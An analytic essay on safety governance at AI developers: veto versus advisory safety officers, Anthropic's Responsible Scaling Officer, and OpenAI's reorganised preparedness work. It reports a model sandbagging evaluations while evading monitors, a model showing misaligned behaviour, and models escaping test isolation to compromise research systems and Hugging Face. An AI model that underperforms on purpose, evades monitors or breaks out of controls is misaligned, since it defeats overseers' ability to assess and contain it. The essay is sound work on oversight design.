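When the chief executive and the safety executive must both approve a release, an unsafe model gets out only if both miss the danger, which happens in 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of cases. Both pass a safe model in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of cases, so they block 19% of safe models. If the safety executive only advises, both rates fall between these and the rates for a chief executive deciding alone. The chief executive misses 30% of unsafe models. The safety executive also misses 30% of those and objects to the other 70%, but the chief executive overrides half of the objections, so 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.35) = 19.5% of unsafe models are released. The chief executive alone blocks 10% of safe models.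 The safety executive objects to a tenth of the remaining 90%, and half of those objections succeed, which raises the share blocked to 14.5%.

Whether the veto is worth having depends on how common unsafe models are. If 5% are unsafe, 1,000 releases would include 50 unsafe models and 950 safe ones. Compared with a single decider, the veto prevents 10.5 unsafe releases and blocks 85.5 more safe models. It therefore pays when an unsafe release costs more than about eight times as much as wrongly blocking a safe one:

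(0.95 × 0.09) ÷ (0.05 × 0.21) ≈ 8.1

If only 1% of models are unsafe, the figure rises to about 42. This supports limiting a veto to models near a capability threshold, where unsafe models are presumably more common.

Most unsafe releases would not end in a catastrophe, so the expected cost of one may be less than eight times the cost of wrongly blocking a safe model. Suppose an unsafe release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage, a figure in the range that OpenAI counts as severe harm. The expected cost is $200 million, so the veto is worthwhile if wrongly blocking a safe model costs less than about $25 million. A six-week delay to a leading company's main product could easily cost more. If the chance is 1 in 100, the limit rises to about $245 million, and the veto looks much better. These figures leave out deaths, and the result depends on a probability that nobody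 can yet estimate well.

The choice between advice and a veto also depends on which objections the chief executive overrides, and the dispute over a safety executive's veto is largely about this. In the table, sound and mistaken objections are equally likely to be overridden, and a veto is also better than advice if an unsafe release is more than about eight times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. If the chief executive judges advice well, and overrides 80% of mistaken objections but only 20% of sound ones, a company that relies on advice releases 13.2% of unsafe models and blocks 11.8% of safe ones. A veto is then better only if an unsafe release is more than about 33 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. If the chief executive instead overrides 80% of sound objections and 20% of mistaken ones, perhaps because the most dangerous models are also the most valuable to sell, the ratio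 falls to about two.

Diluted accountability can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If each reviewer becomes careless because the other is also checking, and each misses 55% of unsafe models, together they release about 30% of them, which is no better than one careful person deciding alone.

The assumption that the two reviewers make independent mistakes matters even more. If they make exactly the same errors, requiring both approvals still releases 30% of unsafe models and blocks 10% of safe ones, just as a single decider would. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it releases 19.5% of unsafe models and blocks 14.5% of safe ones. In this example, choosing a safety executive whose errors are that closely correlated with the chief executive's produces the same error rates as having an independent adviser whom the chief executive overrides half the time.

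Two reviewers can make the same error because they share incentives or because they rely on the same evidence. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, even honest and brave reviewers will both see a reassuring report. They may still disagree at random about safe models, each worrying about a different result. In the extreme case, requiring both approvals would release 30% of unsafe models and block 19% of safe ones, which is worse than having one decider.

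OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. The model did so under instruction, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But if a model did this unprompted, the head of preparedness, the SAG and the chief executive would all receive the false low score in the same Capabilities Report. Adding another reader would help much less than giving one of the existing readers a separate source of evidence, such as an outside laboratory that designs its own tests.

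## One named officer or a committee

OpenAI has an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Anthropic makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out its whole safety framework, and lists approving releases among the RSO's duties. Having a single officer should make it clear whom to blame for a bad decision. A committee will usually know more, and may be harder for a chief executive to pressure.

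### The officer's duties in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025 and was the last version before a complete rewrite. In it, Anthropic made the RSO responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the policy was well designed and that staff followed it. The officer had seven duties:

- proposing changes to the policy to the board of directors
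- approving decisions to train or deploy a model, based on assessments of its capabilities and safeguards
- checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy
- overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether the work had enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that the company had broken the policy
- promptly telling the board about any breach that posed a material risk
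- deciding what the policy meant where its wording was unclear.

This post is much stronger than that of OpenAI's head of preparedness. But the officer was required to report only breaches to the board, which don't include disagreements with the chief executive about whether a model is safe enough.

The RSO could also make some decisions alone. Anthropic normally gave a model a full assessment only if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements had accumulated, but the RSO could order one anyway. If a model was found to be just below a capability threshold, the RSO could limit further training before stronger safeguards were ready.

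The chief executive and the RSO made the larger decisions. Staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was safely below the threshold, and the two officers decided whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, the company had to treat the model as over the threshold. The two also judged whether the safeguards were adequate. If they chose to deploy, they first had to send the decision, the report and any feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, but they did not need approval from either.

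Anthropic did not explain what would happen if the chief executive and the RSO disagreed. The RSO's duties included approving deployments, so a release seems to have needed approval from both, which would give the RSO a veto.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Version 3.0 replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: test results had been much more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the old policy would eventually have required. Four smaller updates followed, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December.

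Anthropic's main document is now the Risk Report. It covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model the company judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Under its procedure, in-house experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.

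The chief executive and the RSO used to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead, but now they normally do so "promptly" after approving a report. The company can also launch a model between two Risk Reports, though it publishes a separate analysis of the model's risks if the model is significantly more capable. The RSO is still responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, but the policy no longer sets out, step by step, how the two executives decide on a single release. I think this is a loss, because the best reason to have such an officer is to make clear who decided what.

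The duty to tell the board about serious breaches has moved from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to the company as a whole, so no particular person now has to do it. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly when it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, and to update directors every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. The board should therefore hear about reports more often than before.

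Version 3.0 also changes how the officer can argue against a release. Under version 2.2, an RSO who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to the company's promise not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate ones. Williams and Freund report in a GovAI research post, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place. They worry that this makes unacceptably risky releases more likely, but they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they note that the old policy already allowed an exception when competitors were less careful. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force an expensive delay.

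Williams and Freund conclude that an honest statement of the company's limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They may be right about the company, but the change makes the officer's job harder. Anthropic made clear in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, so the officer can still argue for a pause. But instead of citing a rule, the officer now has to persuade the chief executive that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, or withhold approval based on personal judgment, which takes more nerve.

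### When two executives are not enough

Anthropic requires wider approval when what it calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that its own models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' models already pose. In these cases, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Suppose the report finds that a model could help a small group build a biological weapon, the safeguards would probably fail against a determined attacker, and two rivals already sell models that are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the RSO could not approve the report on that basis alone. If they instead conclude that the safeguards are good enough regardless of what rivals sell, their own approval is sufficient. The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals played a "major" role,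 and executives who want to proceed have an obvious reason to say it didn't.

Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the RSO can therefore require a review without anyone else's agreement, although the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

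The reviewers see almost everything, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their comments. But they receive the report up to a week after the company submits it to the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to respond. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews earlier in future. For now, a review can more easily embarrass the company after a decision than change the decision.

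### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust to help keep the company to its public purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees are meant to be independent, with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. The Trust holds a special class of shares that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. These shares carry no right to profits and no vote on other stockholder matters.

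This power is great but slow. The trustees could replace the directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but not in the few days between a worrying test result and a launch. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust a quicker option by authorising it to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also committed to brief the Trust regularly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report. He urged the trustees to ask for one next time.

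Under the share structure in the October filing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

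If that is right, the Trust's approval in marginal-risk cases is still worth having, because the two executives cannot proceed without it. But the trustees will mostly be judging a report that those executives have already approved. The trustees would be much better placed to disagree if they had asked for the outside review first.

### Who has held the post

Both officers Anthropic has publicly identified were co-founders with another senior job. Sam McCandlish held the post while chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic also began looking for a head of responsible scaling, which suggests the work had become too much for someone running another part of the company.

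Version 3.4 describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", so readers cannot tell from it whether Kaplan still has the job. The public should at least be able to find out who was responsible if something goes wrong.

The officer doesn't do everything personally, either. Proposing changes to the policy is one of the RSO's duties, but Williams and Freund credit Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, with leading the development of version 3.0.

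### Who decides at other developers

In their 2025 frameworks, the other large American developers mostly relied on groups or unnamed senior leaders. When a model reached a warning level, Google DeepMind sent its plans for that model to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, for approval. Meta left the release decision to a leadership team, which could also ask for more testing or stronger safeguards. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision on deployment after staff submitted a written case for it.

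Amazon was more specific about whom testers had to inform. If a model exceeded a critical threshold, they had to report it to the senior vice president in charge of its development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then decided whether to release the model. xAI planned to give each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, an owner responsible for reducing it.

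These companies may have revised their arrangements since, so the table gives the date of each framework.

| Developer | Person or body | Advises or approves | Who can overrule it | What the framework leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | RSO, with the chief executive | Approves | The board | The RSO's name, who appoints the RSO, and what happens if the two disagree |
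| OpenAI (April 2025) | SAG | Advises | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | How often leadership rejects the advice |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Internal councils | Approve | Not stated | Which council handles which case |
| Meta (February 2025) | Leadership team | Approves | Not stated | Who belongs to the team |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or delegates | Approve | Not stated | Which officers |
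| Amazon (February 2025) | Senior leadership | Approves | Not stated | Whose view prevails if leaders disagree |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners | Responsible for reducing a risk | Not stated | Whether an owner can stop a release |

Developers use "approves" for very different arrangements. A leadership team that approves a release may consist entirely of people who want to launch, and a company can describe its ordinary management this way without giving a safety executive any power. Among these developers, only Anthropic gives a specific safety post a share in the final decision.

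Anthropic and OpenAI also differ less than their executives' job titles suggest. Both companies collect advice from a group and leave the decision to named executives. One executive decides at OpenAI, while two decide at Anthropic, including one whose job is to focus on catastrophic risks.

### An ambiguous result before a launch

Each design's strengths are easiest to see when the evidence is unclear and time is short. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Tuesday. The Friday before, it gets the results of a trial in which novices attempted a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. Of the 20 novices who had the model's help, 9 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 20 who had only the internet.

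The model seems to have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +49 points, so the model may have been useless or very helpful. To narrow the interval to 10 points either side, the company would need about 170 people in each group, which would take months.

Anthropic has described the same difficulty. Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so an executive who waits for a clear answer may never get one.

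If the decision belongs to one officer, it can be made by Friday evening. Lind, the safety executive from the earlier example, reads the results, rules that the company must treat the model as dangerous, and withholds approval until a better filter is running. Everyone knows who made the decision and whom to ask about it.

But Lind's training is in machine learning, and Lind has not noticed that the trial left out the step at which novices usually fail. A virologist would have noticed immediately. If a committee includes a virologist, a security specialist and someone who knows how customers use the product, one of them has a fair chance of spotting what the others miss. An officer can ask for advice, but has to know which question to ask, and the right person may not be reachable on a Friday evening.

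If two members of a safety committee want to release a model, two want to hold it, and the chair wants more data, the outcome depends on whether the company can launch without the committee's recommendation. Under OpenAI's rules, leadership can go ahead without one. If the company needed the committee's approval, the launch would wait. Either way, the split can leave no member feeling responsible for the result.

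A committee can judge better than one officer, but the advantage shrinks when its members rely on the same information. Suppose each of five members has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority will be right about 84% of the time. If in four cases out of ten all five instead follow the same summary, which is also right 70% of the time, the figure falls to about 78%.

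Pressure can reverse the committee's advantage. Suppose an approaching launch makes everyone want to see the result as harmless, so that each member has only a 40% chance of being right when the model is dangerous. A majority of five will then be right only 32% of the time, and adding more members with the same bias would lower that figure further. A committee resists pressure only if some of its members don't feel it, perhaps because they work in another part of the company or outside it.

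The voting rule matters as well. If each of five members independently has an even chance of being brave enough to object to a release, a committee that needs a majority to stop it is no more likely to do so than one equally brave officer. Letting any single member stop the release raises the chance to about 97%, but it also blocks many harmless models, because one nervous member is enough.

A committee is harder to punish than a person. A chief executive can quietly replace one officer and give a polite reason, but the departure of five committee members would attract attention. However, committee members can protect themselves by saying nothing, which isn't an option for an officer who has to sign. I doubt that either design is generally better for resisting a determined chief executive.

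In February 2026, before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO were responsible for that judgment. Anthropic decided that the model could not, but admitted that the possibility was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that its argument did not rest on the threshold alone. On a related question, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated research.

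For cases like these, I would want a group to examine the evidence and one officer to rule on it by a fixed deadline, with no release before the ruling. The group would write down its disagreements before hearing the officer's view, because people are less likely to mention a doubt once the boss has decided.

Anthropic already does part of this. It asks for internal criticism of a Risk Report, gives the criticism to the chief executive and the RSO before they decide, and later passes it to the board and the Trust. It must also show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of part of the assessment. This procedure applies to the periodic reports, so it offers less protection when a difficult result arrives four days before a launch.

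### A founder as the reviewer

When the RSO is also the chief technology officer or the chief science officer, the person approving a model may have helped to build it. Such an officer is likely to believe in the research behind the model and to have friends who spent a year on it. A founder also has a stake in the company's success, and Kaplan, a co-founder, would share control of the founders' votes under the structure in the October filing. Even an honest officer who has watched a model improve every day may find it hard to see the model as dangerous.

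Founders who have worked together for years may also make the same mistakes, in which case the second approval adds little. Shared mistakes are likely if the chief executive and the chief science officer agree about how AI works, which dangers are realistic and why the company must stay ahead.

Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. These arrangements would help if an officer hid a test result, but much less if the officer honestly chose the more convenient reading of an ambiguous one, since that breaks no procedure.

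When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It deserves credit for publishing these findings. It also judged for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk, and later relaxed the timetable because, it said, rushed tests were worse. That explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing from someone who had not been responsible for meeting the original deadline.

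Defenders of the arrangement reply that only a founder has the standing to stop a launch. A newly hired executive who tells several hundred people to abandon a release needs the chief executive's support, and may not get it. A founder can go directly to the chief executive, knows which technical excuses are weak, and can get engineers moved to the problem the same day. Colleagues are also less likely to dismiss a founder's objection as a misunderstanding of the work.

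I find this fairly persuasive, but standing makes an officer's objections more effective without making the officer more likely to object. Suppose a founder objects to 40% of unsafe models and always prevails, while an outsider objects to 70% but the chief executive overrides half of those objections. The founder then stops 40% of unsafe models and the outsider stops 35%. If the chief executive overrides only 40% of the outsider's objections, the outsider stops 42%, more than the founder. Nobody has measured these rates at any AI company, so a confident claim that either kind of officer is better goes well beyond the evidence.

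A company could avoid the choice by dividing the job. An executive with no part in building the model would make the official finding about its risk, and the founder could not change it. The founder would have the power to stop the release, and would have to answer in writing for releasing the model despite a bad finding. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by having in-house experts draft its Risk Reports. But the chief executive and the RSO decide both whether the experts' assessment is adequate and how the company will respond, so a founder who serves as RSO can still revise an inconvenient finding before having to act on it.

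## Independence and the reporting line

A safety executive is independent to the degree that their post, pay and information do not depend on the people whose plans they review. A founder who approves a model after helping to build it clearly lacks independence. The case is harder to judge when an executive has never trained a model but has a boss, a bonus and test results that all come from the research department.

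### Four tests

Four questions show how independent a safety executive is:

- Who hires and dismisses the executive?
- Who sets the executive's pay and targets?
- Who supplies the executive's information?
- Can the executive reach the board alone, without the chief executive's permission or presence?

The power to dismiss matters even if nobody uses it, because an executive who fears being fired may object less often. When an executive is dismissed, outsiders also struggle to tell why. In February 2026, according to CNN (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and denied that the firing was related to issues she had raised.

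That product had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and either account may be true. But most of her former colleagues probably can't tell which is, and anyone planning an unpopular objection will remember the case. OpenAI faced the same suspicion in October, when it defended firing several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If a company needs its independent directors' approval to dismiss a safety executive, it can still remove a bad one, and it has a much better answer when people suspect retaliation.

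Pay can create dependence even if nobody intends it. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness a salary of $555,000 plus equity, and by August 2026 it was preparing a share sale that could value the company at around $1 trillion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Suppose an executive's shares would be worth $10 million at that valuation. A delayed launch that lowered the company's value by 2% would cost the executive $200,000, more than a third of the advertised salary. The shares would also fall after a catastrophe, which gives the executive some reason for caution. But the executive could lose at most $10 million that way, while other people would bear nearly all of the harm.

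Targets matter too. If the company rewards Lind, the safety executive in the earlier example, for finishing every review before the planned launch date, Lind will learn to ask for less testing. Rewarding Lind for the share of serious flaws that testers found before users did would encourage more testing, but that share would be harder to measure.

The third question is whether Lind can get information without relying on the product team. Lind cannot object to a test result that the team never forwarded, and therefore needs permission to open the raw logs and run new tests on any saved copy of a model without explaining why.

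The board's outside members usually hear about the company from the chief executive. A safety executive who can speak to them only with the chief executive in the room will probably soften the message. A private meeting every quarter works better than a right to request one, because everyone will take a request as a sign that something is wrong.

An executive can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. If only the board can dismiss Lind, but the product team picks the evidence, Lind will be willing to object but badly informed. Sitting among the researchers would let Lind see every result, but Lind might keep quiet about them if the head of research writes Lind's annual review.

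### Three lines of defence

Many companies, banks in particular, organise their risk management as "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line gives them expert help, and monitors and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. In a bank, a trading desk belongs to the first line and the chief risk officer to the second.

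Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out what this would look like at an AI company.

| Line | Who belongs to it at an AI company | What they do about risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology officer or chief scientist | Find and reduce the risks of their own projects |
| Second | A risk team under a chief risk officer, with legal and compliance staff | Advise the first line, and check whether its measures work |
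| Third | Internal audit | Test the whole arrangement and tell the board what is wrong with it |

In Schuett's model, the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal auditors report separately to the board, because part-time directors need an ally inside the company who does not work for the executives the board oversees. The auditors could use their own red team to check whether the first two lines of defence had missed a risk, or look for ways researchers could get round a policy. In 2022 Schuett found that medium-sized AI laboratories usually had neither a dedicated risk team nor an internal audit team.

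A head of preparedness works across the first and second lines. Building a filter against dangerous requests is first-line work, and judging whether the filter is good enough is second-line work. In its job listing, OpenAI asked for one person to lead both. Schuett advised AI companies, somewhat tentatively, not to give second-line duties to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility.

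Critics of the three lines say the second line can fail in several ways. Its members can work so closely with the people earning the profits that they adopt the same appetite for risk. They may lack the skill to challenge a specialist, or may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Three layers of checking can also make everyone feel safe while nobody takes charge.

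Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but that only measures how widely it is used. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, researchers found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Managers' impressions are weaker evidence than a count of accidents. The model is therefore most useful for seeing which jobs a company has combined.

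### The July reorganisation at OpenAI

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI divided its safety work among several groups. Zico Kolter, chair of the board's safety committee, described them when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. About 200 people worked on safety, according to The Verge's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The safety systems team built guardrails and ran evaluations, the preparedness team handled the Preparedness Framework, and the alignment team helped train models to act on human values. Other teams wrote the rules for model behaviour and conducted investigations.

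In July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced the same week that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) bases this account on Chen's memo and describes the departure as following the reorganisation. The article includes no reason from Chen or Heidecke for the departure.

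*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, added that Glaese reports to Chen and argued that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. In Schuett's terms, Chen runs the first line, so OpenAI put its second line under executives who are also responsible for research.

If that chain is right, an objection from OpenAI's cybersecurity lead has to pass Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches Sam Altman, the chief executive. If each of them settled one in five serious objections without passing it on, only about half would reach Altman (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). Release decisions have a shorter route, because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendations directly to the company's leadership. But many choices, including who works on what and how soon testing starts, never come to the SAG as release decisions.

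The arrangement may be less new than it looks. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Nobody has published a full chart of the earlier reporting lines, so outsiders know more about the new structure than about how much it changed.

### The August dispute

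The Financial Times reported on 17 August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested.

| Point | Where it stands |
| --- | --- |
| Separate senior people lead the work on different risks | Agreed |
| The leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks report to Jain | OpenAI's statement, which nobody has contradicted |
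| Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness | Reported after OpenAI's reply, but absent from the quoted statement |
| The preparedness team still exists | Disputed |
| The change strengthens safety work | Disputed |

Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) is the source of the report about Scandinaro. It corrected Engadget's original story and said his change of role was the only change to the team. Constantin noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

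A team's name doesn't show whether it still has a leader or whether its members still work together. It would be more useful to know whether the three leads share staff, argue over each other's findings and write a joint assessment. Constantin concluded, in an article written before OpenAI replied, that no single team now had an overall view. OpenAI says Jain has that view, alongside the other duties of a head of safety.

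Someone needs to be responsible for all the risks, because they overlap. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, it used cyber skills, but the company also had a model acting outside its instructions and an internal test with no monitoring. The cyber lead and the person responsible for self-improvement might each reasonably have treated the model acting outside its instructions as someone else's problem.

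Jain's position also became less clear. In July she was interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. In August a spokesperson called her "our head of safety" but did not say whether the search had ended. An interim head depends heavily on the people who will decide whether to make the appointment permanent, which is a good reason to keep interim safety appointments short.

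David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports for 12 launches, also resigned in October. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture of moving quickly from launch to launch more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

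### Why integrate

OpenAI's leaders defend the new structure as a way to give safety staff more influence. Chen told Zeff that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". Greg Brockman, the company's president, similarly argued for "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", Calcalist reported.

They have a good argument, because many of the best safeguards are possible only while a company is building the model. By the time a separate reviewer sees the finished model, the company has already chosen the training data and the rewards, and the reviewer can do little except add filters or ask for a delay. The week Heidecke announced his departure, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. A separate reviewer might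 have noticed that behaviour, but only the people training the model could have removed its cause.

Integration also addresses two criticisms of a second line. Safety staff who work on training runs keep their technical skills, and they hear about strange results in conversation, weeks before they would read about them in a report.

Separate teams have also been easy to abolish. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI created the team in 2024 and later moved its seven employees elsewhere. Executives can close a small team without disturbing any product, but removing safety engineers from every training run would be much harder because the runs would depend on their work.

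### Why separate

The argument for separating safety from research holds even if everyone at OpenAI is honest. Suppose a vice president answers for both, and her safety staff want four more weeks because the evidence about a new model is ambiguous. Her researchers have worked towards Tuesday's launch for a year, and she has promised Chen that they will make it. She could sincerely believe that the safety staff are being too cautious. An executive with no stake in the launch date might reach the same conclusion, but the rest of the company would have more reason to trust it.

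Separate bosses also make disagreements visible. If research and safety have different leaders, neither can overrule the other, so the dispute goes to the chief executive, who learns who holds each position. If both report to the same vice president, she can settle it herself, and the chief executive and the board may see a unanimous recommendation without learning that anyone disagreed.

Chen and Robinson drew different lessons from OpenAI's faster pace. Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted to bring safety closer to research so that it could keep up. Robinson thought the pace left too little room for care. He also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding problems and then improving the guardrails. He wrote that this approach "guarantees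 periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Integrating safety with research suits a company that can learn from its mistakes, but if a mistake must not happen even once, somebody has to be willing to stop beforehand.

But Robinson's complaint does not quite support a new reporting line, because a separate safety department at a company that is always rushing will also be short of time, and people can ignore it more easily than they can ignore a colleague at the next desk.

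### Where the two positions part

Both sides want safety staff to start early and assessors to understand the model, but they disagree about why companies misjudge dangerous models. A company should integrate safety staff with developers if assessors usually know too little, and separate them if assessors usually know enough but have reasons to interpret the evidence favorably.

In a hypothetical example, an integrated assessor learns of 90% of serious dangers but, under pressure to launch, acts on only 60% of those, and so stops 54% overall. A separate assessor learns of only 65% but acts on 90% of those, and so stops about 59%. Small changes to these invented figures would reverse the order.

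Suppose that integrated staff look for dangers and a separate assessor judges what they find. If the staff pass on everything they find, the company stops 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the dangers, far more than under either arrangement alone. If they pass on only 70%, the company stops about 57%, and dividing the work gains almost nothing. The assessor therefore needs direct access to the raw results.

The public evidence doesn't show which kind of error is more common at OpenAI. The company admitted that it had underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face breach, which sounds like a lack of knowledge, but outsiders don't know whether anyone had asked for monitoring and been told to wait. Some studies of banks compare reporting lines directly, but their findings may not apply to AI companies, because a bank's risk officer can understand loans without helping to design them.

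### Which work to separate

A company can split its safety work across different parts of the organization. Where each task belongs depends on whether it changes the model or evaluates it.

| Work | Place | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data, designing rewards, training refusals | Integrated | Staff can do this only while building the model |
| Building monitors and filters | Integrated | The builders know how the product works and can fix faults quickly |
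| Attacking those safeguards | Both | Builders find the easy flaws early, and outsiders find what the builders assumed away |
| Modelling threats | Both | Researchers know what is coming, but may be slow to imagine its misuse |
| Setting thresholds and choosing the tests for release | Separate | A small change in either can decide the result |
| Finding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Separate | This is the judgment that launch pressure distorts |
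| Writing the safety report and investigating accidents | Separate | The authors may have to criticise the people who built the model |

At OpenAI, this would leave most safety engineers under Glaese. The leads for the three risks would work for one head of preparedness outside the research department. That head would report to the chief executive and meet the board's committee alone. This reporting line would protect the head's independence only partially, because the chief executive also wants launches to happen. Requiring the committee's consent to any dismissal of the head would add some protection. Anthropic would face the same choice if its Responsible Scaling Officer also ran research.

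Integrated engineers would have to remain responsible for the risks of what they build. Otherwise they may treat safety as the assessors' problem and submit whatever they think will pass. Schuett's first line manages its own risks for this reason, and the second line's approval does not remove that duty.

The assessors' knowledge would also go out of date. An evaluator who left a research team two years ago may not know how people now get the best performance from a model, and would underestimate what it can do. The company could bring in researchers for a year at a time, but a researcher who expects to return to the same boss will hesitate to embarrass that boss. Sending them back to a different part of the company would help, as would letting the head of preparedness, instead of their old manager, set their pay for that year.

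## Control over training, internal use and resources

A head of preparedness who reports to the chief executive and meets the board alone may still have no say over what researchers do before a launch. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A veto over releases would therefore have made no difference.

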